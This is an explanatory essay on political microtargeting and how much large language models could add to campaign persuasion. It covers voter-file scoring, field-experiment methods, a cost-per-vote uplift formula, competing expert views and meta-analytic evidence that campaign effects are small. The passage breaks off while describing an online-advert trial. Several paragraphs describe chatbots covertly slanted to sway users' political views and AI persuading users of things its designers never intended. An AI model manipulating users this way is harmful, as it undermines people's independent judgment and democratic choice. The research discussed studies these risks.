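# How much AI could add to political microtargeting: the evidence from campaign experiments

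## What microtargeting is and how its effect is measured

Political microtargeting is the use of data about individual voters to decide whom a campaign contacts and which message each person gets. Politicians tailored their messages to their audiences long before they had such data. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, notes that Harry Truman sent observers ahead to each stop on his 1948 train tour to learn about local concerns. From the early 2000s, electronic voting records and cheap computing let American campaigns tailor messages to individual voters. The practice became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that used the personal data of millions of Facebook users to design advertisements, including some for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign.

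Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could take microtargeting further because they can write a different message for every voter and answer the voter's replies. The number of votes this would add depends on how well campaigns already perform without these models.

### From the voter file to the doorstep

In the United States, microtargeting starts with the voter file, the official register that nearly every state keeps so that only eligible citizens vote and nobody votes twice. It records each person's address and date of birth, often a phone number, and which elections they voted in, but not whom they voted for. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes what campaigns build on this file. David Nickerson had directed experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign, and Todd Rogers had co-founded the Analyst Institute,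 which uses field trials to improve the methods of progressive groups.

Analysts supplement the file with census figures for the neighbourhood, past results for the precinct (the local voting district), and the campaign's own records of who gave money, volunteered or opened the emails about taxes. They can also buy consumer data, which has caused the most alarm. Nickerson and Rogers think many of the claims about it are overblown. Data on magazine subscriptions and car purchases is expensive and covers few people, and most consumer variables add nothing to a prediction once the analyst knows how the person behaved before. Income, for instance, stops helping to predict turnout once the model includes past turnout. The most useful thing a campaign buys is a current phone number. Brokers may well sell fuller files now than in 2014, but the extra data would still have to improve on predictions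 made from past behaviour.

Analysts use all this data to calculate scores for everyone on the file. A turnout score is the estimated probability that a person will vote. A support score, usually from 0 to 100, estimates how likely the person is to prefer the candidate. A responsiveness score estimates how much contact from the campaign would influence the person. According to Harvard's *The Business of Predicting and Winning Elections*, analytics companies survey thousands of people on the file, fit a statistical model that links their answers to the file's data, and use it to score everyone they did not survey. To estimate responsiveness, they run a small randomized trial inside the survey, in which some respondents hear about a policy position and others do not, and look for the kinds of people whose support shifts.

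A support score of 50 means that about half of the people with that score prefer the candidate. All of them may hold firm views that the data do not reveal, so a score of 50 does not mean that a person is undecided.

Campaigns use the scores to decide whom to contact and for what purpose. People who are likely to vote and have middling support scores get arguments. People who clearly favour the candidate but often stay at home get reminders to vote. Firm supporters who always vote need neither, and reminding the opponent's supporters to vote hurts the campaign. By 2014, analysts had begun to replace hand-built models with machine-learning algorithms that search the data for patterns. Targeting "without AI" therefore still includes prediction by computer, and the doubt is about how much value AI that writes and converses would add.

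### Targeting and tailoring, persuasion and mobilization

Targeting is choosing whom to contact, and tailoring is changing a message's content to suit the person or group receiving it. A campaign that sends the same leaflet to 20,000 well-chosen people is targeting without tailoring. Writers use these terms differently. *Does Microtargeting Work?*, by Jacobs-Harukawa, makes the same distinction but uses "microtargeting" only for the choice of recipients. Druckman uses "targeting" for messages deliberately matched to their receivers, which excludes a general message sent to a well-chosen list. A reader who misses these differences can credit tailoring with votes that came from choosing whom to contact. This matters for estimating what AI could add, because a language model would mainly improve tailoring.

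Persuasion means changing which candidate or policy a person supports. Mobilization means getting people who already agree with a campaign to act, for example by voting or signing a petition. Kalla and Broockman point out in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates* that mobilizing a supporter adds at most one vote to a campaign's margin, while winning over an opponent's voter can add two, because the opponent also loses a vote. Researchers can look up turnout in the voter file after the election, but to measure vote choice they have to ask people and rely on their answers.

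### How researchers measure the effect

Campaigns contact the people they expect to respond well, so a simple comparison of contacted and uncontacted voters mostly reflects how the campaign chose whom to contact. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning voters to groups at random. Kalla and Broockman compare this to a drug trial in which doctors choose at random who gets the drug and who gets a sugar pill. If the groups are large, they will be alike on average in everything except the treatment, so a later difference between them estimates its effect.

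In an invented example, a candidate for a state legislature wants to know whether doorstep conversations win votes. Her analysts pick 20,000 likely voters with middling support scores and randomly assign 10,000 of them to get a visit. Canvassers find 3,000 of those 10,000 at home and willing to talk. Afterwards the campaign surveys all 20,000 voters, and everyone responds, which wouldn't happen in a real campaign. The survey finds that 51.2% of the people assigned a visit intend to vote for her, compared with 50.0% of the others.

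The gap of 1.2 percentage points is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned a visit, including the 7,000 who never had one. If the visits changed nothing for those 7,000, the whole gap must come from the 3,000 who talked, and the effect on them is 1.2 ÷ 0.30, or 4 points. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect, which Mathematica's *Estimation and Identification of the Complier Average Causal Effect Parameter* defines as the average impact on those who comply with their assignment. Both figures give 120 votes, which is 1.2% of 10,000 and 4% of 3,000. Applying the 4 points to all 10,000 would wrongly give 400. Comparing the 3,000 to the 7,000 would also be wrong, since people who open the door to a canvasser differ from people who do not.

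Chance also affects the result. With two groups of 10,000 and opinion evenly split, chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 1.4 points in either direction in 95 out of 100 trials. The candidate's 1.2 points fall within that range, so even with this many people, researchers could not rule out that the visits had no effect. Campaign effects are usually small, so trials need either very many people or good information about each person's views beforehand, which lets researchers remove some of the random variation.

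Her trial is a field experiment, run in real conditions where people may ignore the message. In a survey experiment, researchers pay participants to fill in a questionnaire and show some of them the message along the way. Nearly everyone assigned the message sees it, so the effect is easier to detect. But as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) write of chatbots in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, such a design measures how persuasive the conversation is given that it takes place. It does not measure how often people would have that conversation outside the survey. Participants may also attend more closely than they would at home, particularly when the instructions tell them to.

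Some evaluations use raters' judgments of how persuasive a message seems instead of measuring whether it changes people's minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, fault OpenAI's risk assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on such ratings, because they are a poor guide to whether opinions change.

Researchers report effects in different units. Percentage points suit yes-or-no questions such as vote choice. For attitudes measured on a scale, researchers often divide the average change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary, so that they can compare results from a five-point scale with those from a hundred-point one. If a message raises a candidate's average rating by 2 points and ratings have an SD of 25 points, the effect is 0.08 SD. Velez and colleagues report their outcome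 in SDs, in points on a five-point scale, and in percentage points on a hypothetical ballot where only outright support counts as a yes.

There is no fixed rate for converting SDs into votes. If opinion follows a bell curve and people are evenly split on a question, a shift of 0.1 SD moves about 4 people in 100 from one side to the other, because many people are close to the dividing line. If the split is 90 to 10, the same shift moves fewer than 2. The conversion is even rougher in practice because real answers are given on a scale with only a few points. Effects on policy attitudes are also a poor guide to effects on views of candidates, which are more settled for most voters.

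Most of the change in opinion measured a minute after a message may also fade within weeks, and a campaign gains only from what is left on election day. If half of the candidate's 4 points had faded by then, she would gain 60 votes instead of 120. Some researchers therefore question people again later, as Chen and colleagues did after five weeks in one of their trials, but many studies stop at the first measurement.

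### Receiving a message and accepting it

The gap between the 10,000 people assigned a visit and the 3,000 who talked has a counterpart in the political scientist John Zaller's theory of public opinion. His 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, argues that people must first receive a message, by being exposed to it and taking it in, before they can accept or reject it. In a further step, people asked for an opinion sample whatever considerations come to mind. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) traces the first two steps to earlier work on attitude change, including that of the psychologist William McGuire in 1968. In it, Zaller maintains that the core of the model is sound, though he has given up other parts of the book.

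In Zaller's account, attention to politics has opposing effects on persuasion. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, explain that people who follow politics closely receive more messages but are also quicker to notice and reject those that clash with their values. People who pay little attention would be easier to persuade, but messages often don't reach them. Dobrzynska and Blais tested the model on Canada's 1988 election, in which the main issue was free trade with the United States. Attentive voters knew more about the parties' positions but were no more likely than others to judge the issue by their prior leanings. This result, from a single election, counts against the model's claim about who resists persuasion. Reception must still come before acceptance, because people can't accept a message they never received.

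The average effect of a campaign message on everyone assigned to it is the share who receive it times the average effect on those who do. In the invented trial, that is 0.30 × 4 points, or 1.2 points. Chen and colleagues applied the same distinction between receiving a message and accepting it to AI. They argued that almost all research on persuasion by language models had studied acceptance and assumed that people receive the message.

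### The extra votes from AI

Reception costs money, and a campaign has a fixed amount of it. The votes it can buy are therefore

net votes = (budget ÷ cost per person reached) × effect per person reached

where "reached" means that the person actually received the message, and the effect is the one that remains on election day. Suppose the candidate spends $45,000 and each doorstep conversation costs $15, counting the time canvassers spend at doors where nobody answers. She reaches 3,000 people and, if the 4 points last, gains 120 votes. The cost per net vote is the cost per person reached divided by the effect, $15 ÷ 0.04, or $375. The formula counts votes added to her total; where they come from her opponent, her lead grows by up to twice as much.

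Uplift is the number of net votes with AI minus the number from the best method without it, for the same money:

uplift = net votes with AI − net votes with the best method without AI

The measured effect of an AI campaign depends heavily on what it is compared with. Nickerson and Rogers faced the same problem when they tried to put a value on predictive scores, and asked whether to compare them with no targeting at all or with the rules of thumb that campaigns had used before. An AI campaign will look far more impressive compared with no campaign than with a competent one that has a good list and a message it has already tested.

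The formula also assumes that every dollar has the same effect, which is true only over a limited range of spending. Campaigns contact their most promising voters first, they eventually run out of new people to reach, and a fifth or sixth contact with the same person has less effect than the first.

AI could change the result in four ways. One is by making writing cheaper, which lowers the cost per person reached, though usually not by much. If the canvassers' script cost $1,000, it accounts for 33 cents of each $15 conversation, and a free script would bring the candidate about three more votes. The saving grows when a campaign wants many versions, since fifty scripts at that price would cost more than her entire budget.

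Those versions are useful only if AI can also match messages to voters better and so raise the effect per person. If tailored scripts raised the effect from 4 points to 5, the same 3,000 conversations would yield 150 votes instead of 120. Jacobs-Harukawa separates two sources of such a gain, "better allocations" and "better advertisements". A campaign can test several messages and show everybody the strongest without any data on individuals, so the effect of matching is only what it adds beyond that.

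A third possibility is a more persuasive medium. Leaflets and adverts stay the same whatever the reader thinks of them, but Chen and colleagues argue that in a conversation the persuader can draw people in, address their particular doubts and fit the argument to what they have just said. Human canvassers already do this, but Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues note in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (2026) that such conversations are hard to scale because they need skilled people. A chatbot only as persuasive as a canvasser would not raise the effect above the figure for doorstep canvassing, but it might let a campaign hold conversations where it now sends leaflets.

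Finally, AI could lower the cost of contact. Nickerson and Rogers estimate that a volunteer reaches two to four people an hour at the door and 10 to 15 by phone. Software has no such limit, and cutting the cost per conversation from $15 to $12 would add 30 votes, as many as the better scripts. But labour is only part of that cost. People still have to answer the phone or open the chat, and the campaign may have to pay for advertising or offer a reward to get them to do it. Cheaper conversations may also have a smaller effect. If an AI call cost $3 for each person reached but moved support by only half a point, each vote would cost $600, compared with $375 at the door.

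## Three views of the danger

Researchers who disagree about AI and elections mostly disagree about which of these four routes matter. Some fear that cheaper writing and better matching would together let a campaign tailor its message to every voter. Sceptics reply that campaigns win over so few people that AI has little effect to amplify. Others think tailoring is a distraction and worry instead about what chatbots can do in conversation and who controls the chatbots people already use. Some researchers hold parts of more than one view. Joshua Kalla co-wrote a 2017 paper that put the persuasive effect of general-election campaigns at zero, and he has since helped run several trials of persuasive chatbots.

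### Tailoring for every voter

Psychologists use the term personalized persuasion for tailoring messages to an individual's personality or values. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, explain that this has been hard to do for large numbers of people because the persuader has to find out what each person is like and then write something that appeals to that kind of person. Software has done the profiling for years, since algorithms can estimate personality from Facebook likes, the wording of posts, card spending or a phone's sensors, but people still had to do the writing. If a campaign sorted voters as high or low on five personality traits, it would have 32 kinds of voter and would have to write 320 leaflets instead of ten.

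A language model can write all 320 at almost no cost. Matz and colleagues also expected it to write them well. People tend to write arguments that would persuade themselves, a bias the researchers thought an algorithm would not share, and a model has learned from far more kinds of human expression than any one author could read. One of their short instructions to ChatGPT asked for a political advert for climate action that would suit people who care strongly about fairness. The resulting advert focused on the harm to low-income communities, while the version for people who value loyalty focused on protecting the places they love. If the researchers are right, people should respond best to the version that fits them, whether the advert promotes sneakers, exercise or a political cause.

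Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, describe a "manipulation machine" that would carry out the whole process of microtargeting without human input. A program infers people's personalities from the text they read. A language model rewrites one advert for different personalities, and the program scores each version to check that it suits its intended readers. Simchon and colleagues studied a single trait, openness to experience, which is how far someone seeks out novelty or prefers the familiar. They predicted that the further an advert's openness score was from the reader's, the less persuasive the reader would find it.

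Simchon and colleagues concede that the effect of a good match is small, but argue that automation makes small effects matter. In their simulation, about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 would rate an advert as persuasive if it matched their personality, and fractions of a percentage point often decide elections. The simulation predicts ratings rather than votes, though they defend the measure by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated with attitudes and intentions. Rival campaigns can also use the same tools, which would cancel out part of the gain. Simchon and colleagues expect the benefit to go to whoever is best placed to deliver targeted messages to very large populations.

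Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, had already called personalized persuasion at scale a possible "dramatic force multiplier", since campaigns now rely on door-knocking and advertising, which are expensive and may not work. In one of their imagined cases, someone discusses a candidates' debate they have just watched with an AI romantic partner, which steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate's competence. Such a chatbot would know its user well without any voter file. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* likewise lists the lack of dialogue among the limits on microtargeting so far, along with the burden of profiling people and writing messages.

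Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, voiced similar fears throughout 2023. In May, a senator asked him whether organizations could use language models to make voters behave in specific ways, as Fung and Lessig (2023) recall in *Here’s what it might look like if A.I. is deployed*. Altman replied that he was concerned, according to the version of their essay published in Scientific American. That version, *How AI Could Take Over Elections*, warns that an AI-driven campaign "could be all things to all people". In August, Futurism reported a post in which Altman expected "personalized 1:1 persuasion", combined with high-quality generated media, to be "a powerful force". In another post, quoted at the start of the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he predicted "superhuman persuasion" well before AI became superhuman at general intelligence. In November, however, he said that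 nobody knew for certain how big AI's effect on elections might be (Deschamps, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises concerns about AI’s effect on future elections*).

His company gave the same uncertainty as its reason for a ban. In January 2024 OpenAI wrote that it was still working out how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion, and that "until we know more" it would not let people build applications for political campaigning and lobbying. This reason is precautionary and rests on not knowing the effect, so evidence can strengthen or remove it. It is also narrower than the ban, which covers campaign applications that involve no personalization, such as one that writes a single leaflet for everybody.

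Helen Margetts, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, complained that the leaders of big technology firms had made "grand claims" about microtargeting by language models (University of Oxford, *Effectiveness of large language models in political microtargeting assessed in new study*). She and Kobi Hackenburg had just tested it in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). They had GPT-4 tailor messages to traits such as age and party, and found no overall advantage over its best general message. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz answered that this null result was "expected" because the trial used "simple sociodemographics" and not "rich psychological characteristics". In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts called that puzzling, since party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and campaigns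 actually have them on file.

The two sides therefore expect different results from a trial that compares messages tailored by personality with a good general message and measures opinions afterwards. Teeny still expects tailoring with psychological data to work better. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), he describes "the industrialization of influence" and suggests that people's chat histories could reveal things a voter file does not. He also thinks a message could be tailored to several traits at once, whereas most research has used only one. But according to the same article, AI is for now more useful for choosing whom to show an advert than for personalizing its content, and too much personalization can put people off.

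### A number close to zero

The sceptics start from the 2017 paper by Kalla and David Broockman, whose best estimate was that contact and advertising have no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, offer an explanation. Party loyalty, which often forms early in life, affects how people interpret political news. Most people rely on a few sources they trust, and when new information reaches them, they adjust their views slightly and seldom for long. Mass persuasion can succeed when trusted sources agree, as they did in 2022 when they reported that Queen Elizabeth II had died, but a campaign advert will be contradicted by the other side.

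Suppose that each doorstep conversation in the invented trial had moved support by 0.1 points instead of 4. The candidate's $45,000 would still buy 3,000 conversations, but she would gain only 3 votes. If AI halved the cost of a conversation, she would gain 6 votes. If it also made each conversation 25% more persuasive, she would gain 7 or 8. AI would more than double the return on her money without making any difference to the election.

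*Don't Panic (Yet)* adds five objections to the fear of AI tailoring in particular. One is that AI can write personalized messages, but the evidence that they work better than general ones is thin, and the returns seem to shrink once a campaign tailors to more than a few attributes. Tailoring also needs detailed, current data about each voter. How much of this data a party has depends on its money and its country's laws, and psychological data is among the hardest to get. Simon and Altay doubt that the richer data people reveal to chatbots would escape these limits, or that AI companies would let parties use it.

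The campaign then has to get the message to voters. A chatbot could deliver it, but when Simon and Altay wrote, no AI company had said it would give parties that kind of access. Otherwise the campaign has to buy space on existing platforms, and AI does not lower the price of that space, only the price of writing the message. Voters also tend to dislike messages that fit them too closely, and may think worse of a party they do not already support if it sends one.

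Campaigns may not use the methods available to them. Strategists often override their models on gut feeling, and most stop at the first method that seems good enough. In 2024, according to Higher Ground Labs, a group aligned with the Democrats, most campaign teams used AI only for low-stakes jobs such as drafting emails. But cheap tools make habits easier to change, so this objection will probably weaken with each election. The remaining objection is that tailoring may not be bad. Parties have always spoken to different groups about each group's concerns, and AI could bring good information to linguistic minorities or first-time voters whom the mainstream media serve poorly.

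Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, concedes more. He accepts that chatbots change minds in experiments and that persuasion has become, in theory, very cheap. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Ethan Porter, who researches disinformation at George Washington University, similarly said in The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". These sceptics would expect large effects where researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, and much smaller ones where people can ignore it or leave.

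Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency can now use superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible somewhere, and finds no evidence of them. This counts against claims of large effects more than claims of small ones. Even a randomized trial with 20,000 voters can miss a one-point shift, so nobody would notice one by watching an election from outside. Velez and colleagues' conclusion that survey experiments probably overstate the risk has better support because it comes from a field experiment.

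In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI's larger harm to democracy is lost trust. Governments, parties, platforms and news organizations are adopting AI in their everyday work, sometimes carelessly and often with good intentions. In many countries people already dislike this and expect AI to make these institutions worse. If they think the news is deteriorating, or that politicians use AI to meddle in elections, they may stop trusting both, even if there is hardly any meddling.

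Vote counts would not show this harm, because a campaign could gain no votes from AI and still leave people with less faith in the election. Since belief in meddling is enough to do damage, exaggerated warnings about AI persuasion could add to the harm.

The argument has less evidence behind it than the case against AI's persuasive power. It draws on what people say they expect from AI, but people who expect AI to make institutions worse may not trust them less when they use it. *Don't Panic (Yet)* questions a related claim, that realistic fakes will make people distrust everything, because partisanship, habit and many other things besides AI shape trust in news and institutions. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns fabricated content and the other concerns what institutions do with AI. In both cases, it will be hard to tell how much AI has lowered trust, because trust was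 already low or falling in many countries. One test would be to tell a random half of a newspaper's readers how it uses AI and compare their trust in it with that of the rest. Simon considers elected leaders who ignore the rule of law a greater danger than any of this.

### Conversation, action and control

Hackenburg and Margetts doubt tailoring for a more basic reason than their own null result. They note that earlier research suggests a persuasive political message tends to move most kinds of people in broadly similar ways, and they conclude that the influence of language models may come from their general messages. Tailoring can only help if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose message A moves young voters by 5 points and old voters by 3, and message B does the reverse. With equal numbers of each, matching messages to voters gives an average of 5 points, and either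 message alone gives 4. Now suppose B moves everyone by only 2 points. The two groups still respond differently to A, but A is the best choice for both, so matching adds nothing.

In conversation, a model can use far more of that general material. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues including Ben Tappin and Luke Hewitt, compared AI with professional canvassers and champion debaters. The paper attributes the AI's advantage to how quickly it produces large amounts of information. If this is right, slowing the AI down should make it much less persuasive, while withholding what it knows about a person should make little difference. In one trial, coached experts matched an AI limited to human speed and message length.

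David Rand reached a similar explanation by studying chatbots that argued for political candidates. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes two papers with experiments in four countries. "The more info you give people, the more they change their minds", Rand said in Futurism, and false information seems to persuade as well as true information. *Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) likewise attributes the danger mainly to large volumes of plausible, authoritative-sounding text, with profiling playing a minor part. A rule that banned only personalized messages would not address this danger.

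If AI persuades people through the volume of information it gives them, some models will be more persuasive than others. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Chen, Kalla and Le, compares models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, some told simply to persuade and others told to persuade with information. Differences between them would matter because a campaign can choose which model to use, so the danger would depend on the most persuasive model that complies with its request, however cautious the others are.

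AI might also help campaigns with mobilization. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) examines this possibility using eight issues, each tied to a real British petition. After a conversation, participants could sign the petition with their name and email address and direct 25 pence to the organization behind it. The prediction is that those who had talked with a persuasive AI would sign more often. The sceptics' estimate of zero effect does not rule this out, because Kalla and Broockman were estimating effects on the choice of candidate. Still, signing a petition that is open on the screen takes much less effort than going out to vote, so an effect on signatures may not carry over to turnout.

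The sceptics' point about the difficulty of getting people's attention doesn't apply to the worry about control, because people already open their usual chatbot without a campaign's prompting. Rand warned in Futurism that if AI companies "put a thumb on the scale" and set their models to favour one side, they could meaningfully change people's minds. Burtell and Woodside point out that AI systems may also persuade users of things their designers never intended.

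Simon and Altay admit they cannot rule out a company slanting its own chatbot. They expect users and the press to notice all but the subtlest attempts, and the public and regulators to react. Their argument leaves out the case that most worries others, a slight bias spread over months of ordinary conversations. Velez and colleagues built their eight-week trial around this kind of hidden slant. Uplift does not capture this danger because it measures what a campaign gets for its money, and here the company that runs the chatbot holds the power.

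### Where the views part

The danger depends largely on whether campaigns persuade anyone at all. If canvassing and adverts have almost no lasting effect, giving them better scripts will add only a few votes, as in the candidate's case above. Those who fear mass tailoring would then have to show that tailored messages persuade voters whom general messages don't.

Showing that tailoring adds anything also requires comparing tailored adverts with the best single advert sent to everyone. Simchon and colleagues chose an easier comparison, between adverts that suited their readers and adverts that did not. A tailored advert can beat a mismatched one and still do no better than the best single advert.

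Simon and the researchers who study chatbots now disagree less about conversation. He accepts that talking to a chatbot persuades people more than a static message does, at least while researchers are paying them to talk. They still disagree mainly about whether voters would start such a conversation unpaid and stay long enough to hear the argument. A chatbot that people already use has their attention, but a hidden slant in its answers can influence them only when politics comes up.

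Whether any of this is useful to a campaign also depends on its cost. An AI conversation that moved people by one point would have to cost less than $3.75 per person reached to win votes more cheaply than the candidate's canvassers.

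## Do campaigns change votes?

The 4-point rise in support from the candidate's canvassing was an invented example. In real American general elections, the average effect of campaign contact is much smaller, and the best estimate is close to zero. That estimate comes from Kalla and Broockman (2017), *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, which is the sceptics' starting point. They pooled 40 earlier field experiments and added nine studies of their own.

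### The average in general elections

The earlier studies covered mail, phone calls, canvassing, leaflets, and television and online adverts. Most were randomized experiments, and a few were natural experiments. In some, the researchers had highlighted a large effect on a subgroup they chose only after seeing the results. Kalla and Broockman instead used the average effect across everyone in the study, because anyone who searches enough subgroups will find a large effect by chance. They also asked colleagues for unpublished work and learned of at least five more trials that had found no effect and had never been written up.

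A meta-analysis like this one averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the precise ones. For contact in the last two months before a general election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −0.29 to 0.55. The best guess is that a campaign persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

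That interval is narrow mainly because of one large trial of campaign mail, which found an effect of 0.01 points. Judging by the margins of error in the paper, this trial carries about 70% of the weight in the average. Without it, the average would be about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. This wider interval still includes zero, but its upper end is twice that of the published interval.

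The evidence on personal contact was weaker still. In earlier studies, the average estimated effect of canvassing and phone calls near an election was −2 points, with a margin of error of more than 3 points either way. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran their new studies with Working America, the community affiliate of the AFL-CIO union federation, which canvasses door to door across the country.

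In the randomized trials, voters first took an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that few would connect it with the later visit. Canvassers then delivered either a campaign message or an unrelated one, chosen at random. Both scripts opened the same way, and researchers afterwards surveyed only the people who had come to the door. In the invented trial, 7,000 people who never spoke to a canvasser diluted the result. This design excludes such people from both groups, which makes a small effect much easier to detect.

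The canvassers already tailored their pitch somewhat, asking which issue mattered most to the voter and then describing the candidates' records on it. Even so, the four randomized trials measured in the last two months of the 2016 campaign had a pooled effect of −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, with a margin of error of about 2 points. With the older studies included, the average effect of personal contact was 0.58 points.

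Incompetent canvassing does not explain these results, because the same organization, Working America, raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor and raised turnout by nearly 2 points in North Carolina in 2016. The opposing campaign did not know who was in which group, so it could not have cancelled out the visits by aiming its replies at the people who received them. The great majority of voters had received no other persuasive visit at home, so they had probably not heard from too many campaigns for one more contact to matter.

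### When contact does persuade

The averages look different in other settings, as the pooled estimates show.

| Setting | Average effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months, earlier studies | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| The same period, personal contact only, with the new studies | 0.58 | −0.50 to 1.66 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
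| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

Campaign contact months before an election often raises support for a while. Television adverts for Rick Perry, then running for governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 points, but the effect vanished within a week. Working America's canvass in late summer 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by about 6 points, but the effect was no longer detectable by election day. When the campaigns repeated the same adverts and visits closer to the vote, the repeats had no detectable effect even at first. The evidence that effects fade comes from only four studies, and their margins of error are wide enough that an effect of about a point could have lasted.

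Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to the other information voters receive. Early in the year, a message may have little competition. By October, reporters have covered the candidates' records, the other side has replied, and most people can decide from the party label on the ballot. Fewer Americans than in the past hold views that would pull them away from their own party, so even new information tends to confirm the choice they would have made anyway.

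The other exception is when a candidate holds an unusually unpopular position and a campaign works hard to find the voters who would object to it. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view. Many of them had not realized that the Republican senator did not consistently agree with them. The letters moved votes by almost 4 points. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America used leaflets to attack the Republican governor over a law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. Black voters moved towards his Democratic opponent and white voters moved away. Working America discovered this split only by running a trial, and then changed its targets.

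In a third case, the canvass for Hillary Clinton in Ohio, organizers had also changed their targets based on an earlier trial. Kalla and Broockman warn that all three results could be flukes. If they are real, the hard part was finding out who would respond. A language model could have written the Oregon letter in seconds, but the group would still have had to survey voters to know where to send it, and most people do not answer surveys.

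Primaries and ballot measures differ because voters can't rely on party labels on the ballot. All the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, and voters on a ballot measure choose yes or no on a policy. The evidence for ballot measures is fairly good, though 12 of the 23 estimates come from a single study of mail. The evidence for primaries is thin. The paper describes the effect in primaries as clear, but the confidence interval includes zero, and the seven estimates range from less than half a point to 42 points.

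Evidence from North Carolina supports the explanation better than the primary average does. Canvassers there talked to people about the presidential and Senate races, then left leaflets about the race for governor and a state Supreme Court race in which the ballot listed no parties. The leaflets shifted support by about 9 points in the court race and by 3 or 4 points in the governor's race, where the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The voters and canvassers were the same in both cases, but this was one trial, and some people may still have had the leaflet at home when they answered the survey.

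### What voters already know

The average effect could be near zero because some voters are so loyal to their party that no information could move them, or because others weigh new information sensibly but already have most of it. In *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, Broockman and Kalla (2023) tried to distinguish these explanations during the 2020 presidential race, when Trump had been in office for almost four years and voters knew more about him than about Joe Biden. In four survey experiments, 113,742 people saw messages drawn from a set of 291.

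Messages persuaded people more when they contained more information and when they were about the candidate people knew less about. Some people even changed their vote against their own party, so party loyalty cannot fully explain the results. Broockman and Kalla call the pattern quasi-Bayesian, after the rule in probability theory for updating a belief. Under that rule, the more someone already knows, the less one further fact should change their view.

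The low average therefore depends on circumstances. Campaigns can tell voters little that is new about a well-known president and a well-known challenger, but most people could learn a good deal about a candidate for county commissioner. The result also fits the finding of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues that AI persuades largely by supplying information quickly. But these were survey experiments, in which nearly everybody saw the message.

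The same limit applies to a long series of experiments on campaign adverts. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks between March and election day, a sample of Americans saw either current campaign adverts or one for car insurance. The campaign adverts shifted views of the candidate by 0.05 on a five-point scale. They shifted voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

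Coppock and colleagues found little sign that small average effects conceal large effects on particular groups of voters, as psychologists and political scientists had often suggested. Attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones, and independents moved no more than partisans. People in battleground states, who see far more political advertising, responded much like everyone else. Democrats did respond more to adverts for their own side, but Republicans did not.

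Even "little variation" can include differences that a campaign would care about. The researchers estimate that the true effects on voting intentions varied between experiments with a standard deviation of about 2 points. An advert one standard deviation above the average would then win 2.7 points in a survey, which would be useful in a close race. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* also corrects the p-value of one test for differences between groups from 0.96 to 0.096. The p-value is the chance of seeing at least that much variation if every group responded alike. The corrected value is still above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the conclusion stands, but the data no longer look strikingly uniform.

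The experiments show that the usual political categories do not separate persuadable from unpersuadable voters very well. But the experiments did not measure personality or moral values, the traits Matz and colleagues want to use to tailor messages.

### Eight months of online adverts

Most field experiments test one extra contact, which a prominent pollster compared to feeding someone a single potato chip and then checking whether their health had changed. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested a whole programme instead. Acronym, a left-leaning organization, spent $8.9 million over eight months on online adverts against Trump and for Biden in five battleground states. It targeted voters with middling support scores, most of whom paid little attention to politics, and withheld the programme from a random control group. The average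 person in the treatment group received 754 adverts.

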